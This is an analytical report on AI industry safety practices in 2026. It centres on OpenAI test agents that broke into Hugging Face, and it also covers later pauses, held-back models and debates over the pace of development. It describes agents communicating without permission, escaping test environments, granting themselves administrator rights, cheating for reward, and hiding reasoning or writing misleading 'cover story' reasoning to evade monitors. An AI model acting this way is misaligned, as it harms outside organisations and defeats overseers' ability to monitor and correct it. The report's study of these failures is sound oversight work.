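The reporters read messages in which the two employees explained their worry, and others in which staff asked about weaknesses in the type of software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. The employees wrote the emails before the breach, so hindsight did not shape their warning.

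Other parts of the story, including the claim that OpenAI added no safeguards, come from employees whom the newspaper did not name because they were not authorised to speak. Two employees also said that workers had raised concerns about testing for months, and that the company dismissed their questions or acted on them too slowly.

The executives' answer matters most here, but the evidence for it is less clear. The reporters paraphrased it without saying which executives gave it. They called the emails and the answer "exchanges", so they may have read the answer or heard about it from the employees. Employees did say that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved.

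If the paraphrase is accurate, OpenAI's managers told the people who had raised the problem that the release schedule was the reason for not slowing down. Mira Murati had given the safety teams much the same answer before the GPT-4o launch in 2024. But wanting to release "on time" does not show that competition set the schedule. A company may keep to a date because it has promised a model to customers, because investors expect growth, or because hundreds of people have planned around it. Rivalry probably had some influence on OpenAI's schedule in the first half of 2026, when its managers were worried about Anthropic, though the emails add no evidence of this.

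They also give no sign that executives had moved a release to an earlier date. The managers wanted to keep an existing date. A company without competitors might have done the same, though it would have had less to lose by waiting.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the newspaper that the company was committed to safety and took any security report or concern seriously. He said it had internal channels for raising safety issues, recognised "a need to move faster" on security, and had slowed some AI development. The article contains no denial from him of the emails or the executives' answer. The New York Times is not a neutral party, since it is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article disclosed. But OpenAI had the chance to dispute the central facts and apparently did not.

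The messages may become public. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face breach, and other states asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The full emails would show who answered, which models they referred to, and whether anyone mentioned a competitor.

### The signs that OpenAI missed

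OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, that it should have responded earlier. The dates below come from that account, Axios, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, which summarises the company's longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents communicating without permission and using the internet when they were not allowed to | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this was |
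| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by agents | On-call staff decided that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4 July | Agents' activity caused an internal service to fail | Security staff made repairs, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the tests and traced the link to Hugging Face the next day |

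On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack without knowing that the attackers were OpenAI's agents. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

METR counted about 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Axios reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

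OpenAI did not cite a release date as the reason for any of its decisions in the table. It attributed them to poor escalation, saying that the people who saw the early signs and the people who could have stopped the tests did not share what they knew. That explanation is plausible for May but less convincing for 27 June, when on-call staff traced the alert to the agents and still let the evaluation continue. The agents got into Hugging Face two weeks later. The staff may have felt pressure to keep the tests moving, or they may not have understood what they were seeing.

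*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. This left out the May sighting, the June alert and, by the newspaper's dating, the employees' emails. For anything before July, the public depends on accounts from OpenAI and the unnamed staff.

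### The monitoring that was missing

OpenAI already had programs that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct. It used them on many of its large training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the breach. The company estimated that the system it had in August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

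That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". His colleague Sam Manning said the agents had tried to cover their tracks and change their reasoning transcripts. Still, misconduct had been occurring since May, so even a mediocre monitor would have had many chances to flag something.

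The loss directly concerned alignment, because a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning during a hacking test also collects evidence of whether the agent oversteps its instructions. Looking back, OpenAI also found that during a training run that contributed to the main model, agents had increasingly probed parts of their environment that they were not supposed to touch and communicated without permission. In some cases the training had rewarded them for cheating.

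OpenAI ran its hacking tests at length but without supervising the agents, so it measured their capabilities without knowing what they were doing during the tests. The 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and the agents working on these rarely gave up. No one has said that the company dropped an evaluation or gave its testers fewer days, so this differs from the usual account of shortened testing.

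The executives were probably right that more monitoring would have slowed the tests. After the breach, OpenAI made it compulsory to monitor the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in tests that use tools. It wrote that its new safeguards had taken substantial engineering effort and delayed its research. OpenAI introduced the rule within six weeks of discovering the breach, so it could have done so in the spring if it had been willing to accept the delay. In February it had already acknowledged gaps in its monitoring of internal use.

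It isn't known whether the two employees had asked for this particular kind of monitor.

### Whether the emails concerned the same models

The New York Times did not name the models in the emails, but the description is a poor fit for the model mainly responsible for the breach. OpenAI calls it Internal Model 1, a research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trained it in a series of runs in May and June, never intended to release it, and let only a few employees use it, so executives cannot have been hurrying to get it out on time. Employees who wrote "months before" the July breach would also have been writing before most of that training.

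GPT-5.6 Sol is a better match. It played a smaller part in the breach, and OpenAI was preparing to release it that summer. The emails may equally have concerned GPT-5.5, released in April, or GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later said Astra was not involved. But Axios reports that another internal model from the same family gave itself administrator rights inside OpenAI in a separate test on 19 July.

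The emails show that managers knew of a weakness in how OpenAI monitored its models under test and chose not to spend time on it. The same weakness was present in July. But the executives' answer probably did not concern the model that did most of the damage, so the emails do not show that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because of a rushed launch. Even if executives had agreed in the spring to extend monitoring, they might have covered only models due for release, which would have left Internal Model 1 unmonitored.

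### Robinson on pace and on culture

On 3 October, four days after the newspaper's report, former OpenAI employee David Robinson made a broader complaint in an Atlantic essay headed "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had worked at the company for three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework, and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, according to *‘Time for trial and error is over’*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Few people outside the executive team have probably seen the test results for so many launches.

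He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he thinks necessary. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports his view that he should have stayed and fought for change, but that the company's speed made this next to impossible. He also wrote that AI capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding of alignment. Doubling every testing window would not change this, because testers cannot use methods that have not been invented.

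Most of the essay is about culture. OpenAI practises what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. Robinson thinks this makes periodic failures inevitable, and that they grow as the models become more capable. He traces the habit to "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. He wants AI companies to borrow from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which plan slowly and build in several layers of protection. Before anyone builds much more capable models, he also wants new science to ensure that they behave safely when nobody is looking. NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit* adds that he thinks Silicon Valley has too little experience with dangerous technology.

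Robinson's complaint about launches in quick succession fits a company with close rivals, although he doesn't mention any in his best-known lines. The overconfidence he complained of could have developed without competition. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that he thought stronger incentives for safety had to come from outside the companies. This suggests that he did not expect OpenAI to fix its culture alone, but it doesn't show what had damaged that culture.

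Robinson's account is strong evidence about OpenAI's general standard of care but weak evidence about any single launch. His examples were the Hugging Face breach and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, and both concern containment, not tests cut short before a release. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his alone. His criticism also reflects on his own work, since he led the writing of the reports in which OpenAI had explained why its models were safe to release, and this makes a self-serving motive less likely.

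Pusateri replied that OpenAI makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". According to Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards*, the company also said it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring. By then it had paused some training and withheld a model, which answers the charge that it never slows down. But those steps came after the breach, whereas Robinson was describing three and a half years of launches.

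Gulf News also repeats a report by CTech, an Israeli technology site, that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in August and spread its duties among other teams. OpenAI said it had not eliminated the work. The change came too late to explain anything that happened in July.

### The same kind of failure at other developers

Other companies' models also got out of their tests. Gioino reports that Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during testing, and Anadolu Agency's July 2026 account of Anthropic's disclosure attributes this to misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. According to Axios, Meta said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that its models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. DT Next's copy of the New York Times article also reports attacks by Google's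 models, and states that the attacks by Google's, Meta's and Anthropic's models happened without their developers' knowledge.

Calling the test "misconfigured" explains how a model got out, but not why someone set it up wrongly or why nobody noticed. An engineer could make that mistake because they were tired and rushing to meet a deadline, or because they had enough time but had never seen a model attack anything.

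OpenAI and Anthropic both ran the tests without the safeguards that protect their public products, including safety monitoring. Chan said that running with cyber safeguards off and doing too little red-teaming was "potentially a factor" in recent incidents, though he did not point to a specific case. Testers have a good reason to switch off refusals and filters, so haste isn't needed to explain why those were missing. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because a program that reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff doesn't affect the test score unless someone has cause to intervene.

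Inexperience explains much of this. OpenAI described the breach as the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking without authorisation. The company had built its test environment before it had models able to defeat it. It had tested that environment, and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. All four companies may have reached the same point within months of each other because their models had similar abilities. But inexperience became a weaker excuse for OpenAI with each warning. By 27 June, the company had its own team's observation from May, an alert from its own software, and concerns that employees had sent to executives.

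The evidence of weak security is stronger at OpenAI than elsewhere. Researchers at the firm Hacktron said they found a way into its systems in July and that the company at first objected to their approach. Stuckey called the lengths they had gone to "pretty sad", then apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit, reported a bug that exposed users' private chat logs on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle of the foundation said the report languished until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. OpenAI says it acted immediately on the flaws that independent researchers reported. The researchers did not describe a launch as the obstacle in either case, which suggests that OpenAI was generally slow to respond to security warnings.

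The habit may itself have come from competition. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security firm Abundant Security, said OpenAI's security was what he would expect of a research lab that had grown very fast for four years and "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure". Saxe is an outsider who sells security, and he was describing years of underinvestment, which no single release date could have caused. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee, blamed "very bad security" and sloppy training. He called the problem OpenAI's own "in some sense", but said other companies were not much better.

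The only documented evidence of haste is therefore the executives' answer to their two employees. No comparable exchange appears to have come out of Anthropic, Google or Meta. Anthropic's tests had been misconfigured since April, but it disclosed the incidents only on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its own. Anthropic checked its past tests only after OpenAI's had gone wrong, so it was probably not watching them closely before, whether or not it was in a hurry.

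## Models held back and training paused, 2022 to 2026

When David Robinson criticised OpenAI's pace in October 2026, the company replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It had done both by then. Such cases count against the claim that competition shortened safety testing, because a company that always yielded to competitive pressure would never hold back a finished model. How much they count depends on what prompted each delay and what the company gave up by delaying.

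### Two early delays

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and kept it for safety research. In March 2023, the company wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it had held Claude back because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It released Claude that month, saying that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

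Anthropic delayed Claude's release for about a year, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the middle of that period. Anthropic was worried about starting a race, and it stopped waiting once others had started one. No alarming test result or incident prompted the delay. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, though nobody can say how much an earlier release would have earned.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI delayed an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and modify. On 11 July, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would not release it the following week as planned, because the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". He pointed out that OpenAI could not take the model back once it was out. OpenAI released it on 5 August, about three weeks late.

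With the release, OpenAI published tests in which it had trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It found that even then the model did not reach its "High" level. In April, sources had complained to the Financial Times that OpenAI neglected this kind of test. On the day Altman announced the delay, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model. The extra weeks may also have helped OpenAI prepare its answer, and they cost it little money because it earned nothing directly from a free model.

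### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release is probably the largest commercial sacrifice on record. On 7 April 2026 it announced that only selected companies would get the model, because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) put the group at more than 40 organisations. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's internal red team, expected other companies to release models with similar abilities in six to 18 months.

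Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported the next day that OpenAI was finalising a similar model, which it also planned to offer only to a small set of companies. OpenAI could have gained customers by selling the model openly while Anthropic held back, so its plan is some evidence that one company's caution can spread to another. But both companies faced the same danger, so OpenAI might have restricted its model even if Anthropic had not.

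Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker* in the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches. He has an interest in making the sacrifice sound large, but four months is longer than most of the gaps between OpenAI's releases since GPT-5, so the delay probably did reduce Anthropic's lead.

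Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos is a strong counterexample to the idea that companies always release models as soon as they can. It is weaker evidence about alignment testing, because Anthropic's stated fear was that people would use the model to hack.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

Developers began pausing training and tests, not just delaying launches, after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI discovered in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI had paused the parts of its internal work on Astra, its next model, that did not meet its strengthened controls. According to Axios, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had also kept its largest planned reinforcement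 learning run on hold until 28 August.

Anthropic followed on 31 August, reporting that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and that product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. Diverting these teams probably cost Anthropic more than the pause in training, because it took people away from the products that the company sells.

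Neither company stopped competing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after announcing its measures, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra two days later. By then, OpenAI had rated Astra its first model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would at first give only trusted testers access to the model's strongest hacking abilities. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reason to look careful and to keep growing.

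Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. He also thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. A pause helps safety only if the company uses the time to build such controls.

OpenAI's broadest pause came in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got around a filter on internet access on 20 September and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

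OpenAI has not published an end date for the pause. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196*, around Thanksgiving, that OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, so it had presumably resumed at least some of the paused work within two months.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and Muse

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This case bears most directly on the fourth link, the loss of alignment testing, because OpenAI ran an alignment evaluation, got a bad result, and gave up a launch that was weeks away. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days after the report.

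The timing limits how far the case generalises. OpenAI was under investigation and had just paused its own training, so releasing a model known to overstep its instructions would have been unusually risky for the company. It also had a successor to that model on sale by late November. In April 2025 it had released o3 despite knowing that the model cheated on tests.

There is less evidence about Meta. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had mentioned delaying a model in the company's Muse series over safety and security concerns. He mentioned it while implying that the industry did not need a collective slowdown, and the delay supported his argument that companies can restrain themselves. The report does not say how long the delay was or what problem Meta found.

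### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model, as Amodei announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and is meant to improve the protection of the model's weights (the files that make it up) and "the quality of its alignment". Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it.

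He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was dissatisfied with its progress by January, and that it had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November.

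According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei acknowledged that smaller research projects were continuing and would make up for some of the lost time.

Tech Trenches points out that the delay is hard to verify, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. But the newsletter also supplies the best evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors there that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, which amounts to admitting that caution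 could cost them money.

Anthropic's products did not suffer much in the meantime. The company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

### What prompted each case

| Held back | Period | Main prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First Claude (Anthropic) | Spring 2022 to March 2023 | Fear of speeding up the field |
| Open-weight model (OpenAI) | About three weeks, July to August 2025 | Wish for more tests |
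| Mythos (Anthropic) | February to June 2026 | Test results on hacking |
| Reinforcement learning (OpenAI) | Two weeks in August 2026, longer for the largest run | Incident |
| Outside hacking tests and riskier training (Anthropic) | Several weeks in summer 2026 | Incident |
| Astra's strongest hacking abilities (OpenAI) | From September 2026 | Test results on hacking |
| Training, tests and use with tools (OpenAI) | From September 2026 | Incident |
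| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Planned for October 2026 | Test results on alignment |
| A Muse model (Meta) | By September 2026, length — | Safety and security concerns |
| General release of new frontier models (Anthropic) | From November 2026 | Weak detection of misuse |
| Next pretraining run (Anthropic) | November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest | Company's own higher standard |

Of the nine cases from 2026, only the three in which a company interrupted training or tests, in August and September, directly followed an incident. Companies based their decisions about releases mostly on test results. The table leaves out the suspension of Claude Fable 5 after its June launch because the cause is not established, and a safety finding, a technical fault or an official order would each mean something different.

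No regulator is known to have ordered any of the eleven. Concern for reputation is harder to rule out as a motive, especially for OpenAI, which faced a Senate inquiry and a state subpoena by September. The breach at Hugging Face also made every later decision easier to defend to investors and staff, even where a test result was the immediate reason. Before July 2026 the leading developers had never publicly interrupted training for safety, so the evidence that they will do so comes from a few months when alarm was unusually high.

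### What developers now say about competition

In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development. OpenAI had taken a different approach in a report published the day before, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It wrote that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules. In July, employees of several developers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for greater coordination on the speed of development. Anthropic later said that some of its senior leaders had signed it.

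Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) says two developments changed Amodei's mind. AI systems across the industry had begun to help build their successors, and in the Hugging Face attack a large group of agents had gone after targets that nobody had given them. He still thought the 2023 campaign for a pause had been premature, because models of that time could not deceive or act coherently over long periods.

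He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to employees', that governments and industry together control the pace of progress, and that the United States seek an understanding with China. In his November essay he asked Congress for a law that would, among other things, make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait that does not apply to safety work.

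Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different limit on 22 November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) starts from a measure of how well a model predicts text. Testers record the probability *p* that the model gave to each word or fragment in a sample before seeing it. The average of −log *p* is the log-perplexity, and a lower score means better prediction. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. An internal model that began solving open problems in mathematics scored about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, GPT-4 gave the correct next fragment a typical probability of about 40%, and the internal model about 47%.

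Pachocki wants developers to agree not to go below a certain score until they have met a monitoring milestone, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he expects new and unpredictable abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to 0.70, the top of Pachocki's range, would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

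OpenAI made its fastest progress in pretraining in the same year as its only known pauses, so whatever effect they had on safety, there is little sign that they put the company behind.

### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led an internal research infrastructure team, and left about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). The letter is dated 26 November, and he updated it on 1 December. He thinks Anthropic's founders were sincere, but he argues that this sincerity makes it easier to compromise on safety, because people who believe their company will do more good than its rivals have "a strong altruistic case" for keeping it ahead.

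Zarkesh attributes two of Anthropic's changes to competitive pressure. In February, the company dropped the promise to pause training from its safety framework. It also reversed a decision to end "zero data retention", an arrangement under which it keeps no record of what a business customer does with its models. Zarkesh also gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for using outside evaluators, delaying a training run and moving researchers to safety work.

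Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September, described much the same attitude. In his statement, published in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks well but want to get there first because they believe nobody else will act responsibly.

Two former employees who worked in different parts of the company agree about its motives, which strengthens the first link. The motive they describe goes beyond avoiding lost sales, because people who want to keep influence over the industry would hurry even if the company had all the money it needed. Neither reports that Anthropic shortened an evaluation. Zarkesh writes of "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that might let the company fall behind, and he praises one such decision, the pretraining delay. Faisal (2026), citing Business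 Insider in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*, writes that Anthropic declined to comment.

### Why these admissions are not neutral

When a company says that competition forces it to move too fast, the admission hurts it less than it seems to, because it shifts part of the blame to rivals and supports a rule that would slow them too. It therefore deserves less extra weight than an admission against self-interest usually would.

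Such a rule could protect whoever is ahead when it takes effect. Freedom Bunker reports a related objection to Amodei's plan from Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, who argued that companies that can afford large legal teams would write the rules and then shut others out. OpenAI and Anthropic have both already warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that closed developers stand to gain from scrutiny of them. Zarkesh similarly suggests that OpenAI may believe a limit based on perplexity would suit it better than its competitors.

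The claim that rivals make stopping impossible is also an excuse to continue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Amodei also rejects a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, the publisher of *AI 2027*, replies that the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. He wants much more than Anthropic is offering.

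The executives may be telling the truth, but their statements are poor evidence that pressure from rivals cut any particular test. The statements are good evidence that they feel that pressure, which few people dispute. The parts that could hurt the executives' own companies deserve more trust. Pachocki admitted that his figures would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, and Zarkesh describes such figures as among the most closely guarded information in the industry.

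### Models that staff do not want released

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates said many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain. The most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written misleading "cover story" reasoning to satisfy monitors.

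Some staff wanted to keep such models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

The number of sources makes it hard to doubt that the disagreement exists. The sources' fear about profit is a prediction, though. So far they describe two companies testing models, finding alarming behaviour and not releasing them. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us".

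The first of Anthropic's remarks matters more, because a company uses the models it withholds. In August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company called the model an ordinary experiment that it never meant to release. Withholding some models is therefore no sacrifice. And if a misaligned model does damage inside the company, as in July, withholding it from the public removes only part of the danger, while the rivalry to develop better models goes on.

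Politicians reacted quickly to the report. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* records that Representative Greg Casar wanted the employees to testify and that Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the next year. Six days later, Amodei published his second essay. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) presented the training delay as news, although Anthropic had already mentioned it to investors and to Mills. Within hours, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. By early December, neither company had announced that it would stop training altogether.

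### When caution pays

Competition could also make companies more careful. If customers prefer a safer product, investors fear a disaster and good researchers want to work somewhere responsible, a careful company gains an advantage and its rivals have to copy it. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He writes that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He gives no examples that outsiders could check. He also concedes that a race to the bottom "is very real", and that a company influences its rivals most when it leads, which speeds up the whole field.

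The best-documented example is embedded evaluators. Amodei committed Anthropic to them on 12 September without waiting for other companies. Altman promised almost at once that OpenAI would do the same, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Six companies also endorsed similar steps in a White House accord signed on 29 September. A practice that Anthropic adopted voluntarily, and that gives outsiders access directly relevant to alignment, had spread to its closest competitor in less than three months.

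It is less certain that competition caused this. OpenAI was answering for the Hugging Face attack when Altman made his promise, and would have been under pressure to admit outsiders even if Anthropic had said nothing. The speed of his reply suggests that Anthropic's move at least determined the form of the concession.

Investors' reactions are unclear. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the training delay made headlines, but an index provider was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy. The shares had earlier dropped below their initial price on the morning of Mills's report, but the whole market was falling that week.

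OpenAI's publication of its perplexity figures is a newer test of the mechanism. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026), a regular critic of OpenAI, thanked the company for releasing them despite a real disadvantage to itself. He quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, another regular critic, as saying that this was more than Anthropic had done. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* found no other developer that had agreed to the proposed limits.

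## Can competition be separated from other causes?

Employees can describe how a company tested a model, and sometimes why it hurried, but the company releases each model only once, so nobody can compare its testing with and without a close competitor. The release of GPT-5.2 soon after Google overtook OpenAI comes closest to a natural experiment, but OpenAI has not published an earlier schedule to compare with the actual launch.

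Comparing models does not isolate the effect of competition. The most important models face the closest competition and also get the most careful testing, which may be why METR had more time to test GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Competition, automated testing and the models' abilities all grew between 2023 and 2026, so any of them could have caused a change in testing over those years.

Many specialists assume the effect exists. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds. "Competitive dynamics" scored 3.49 out of 5 for expected severity, level with dangerous capabilities as the highest score. The experts' average estimate was a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. But the survey defined the risk as competition that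 makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so the experts were rating how bad the effect would be, not whether it exists.

A good test of competition's effect needs a change in competitive pressure that is unrelated to how risky the model is. Google's developer conference could provide one, because Google sets the date months ahead, regardless of the risks of OpenAI's next model. If OpenAI repeatedly spent less time testing models that it finished just before the conference, the conference would be the likely reason. The pauses of August 2026 would make a poor test because the incidents that slowed OpenAI and Anthropic also gave both companies a reason to test more carefully.

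### Contested proteins

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. A team with a rival must choose between improving its work and publishing first. Hill and Stein (2025) studied this choice in *Race to the Bottom*, using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores every structure on objective measures of quality, such as resolution, which reflects how detailed the experimental data are.

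Hill and Stein could not observe how worried each team had been about rivals, so they estimated how attractive each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure, using facts such as the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of this ranking with those at the 10th, among 16,215 structures from ordinary university and company laboratories.

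About 6% of the unattractive proteins were the subject of a race, and the share was 3.8 percentage points higher for the attractive ones. Teams finished the attractive proteins about two and a half months sooner, on work that typically took 1.8 years, and the quality of that work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Hill and Stein controlled for the proteins' size and complexity, since attractive proteins might be harder to solve, and this reduced the quality gap by only about 10%. The gap also remained when they compared projects led by the same scientist, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

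The study's best check used "structural genomics" groups, which receive public money to map many proteins and care less about being first. These groups publish only 19% of their structures in journals, compared with 83% for other laboratories. If difficulty explained the whole decline in quality on attractive proteins, these groups' quality should have fallen just as much, but it fell less. Subtracting their decline from that of the ordinary laboratories gives an estimate of the effect of competition. By this estimate, competition made work on attractive proteins more than four months faster and 0.4 standard deviations worse.

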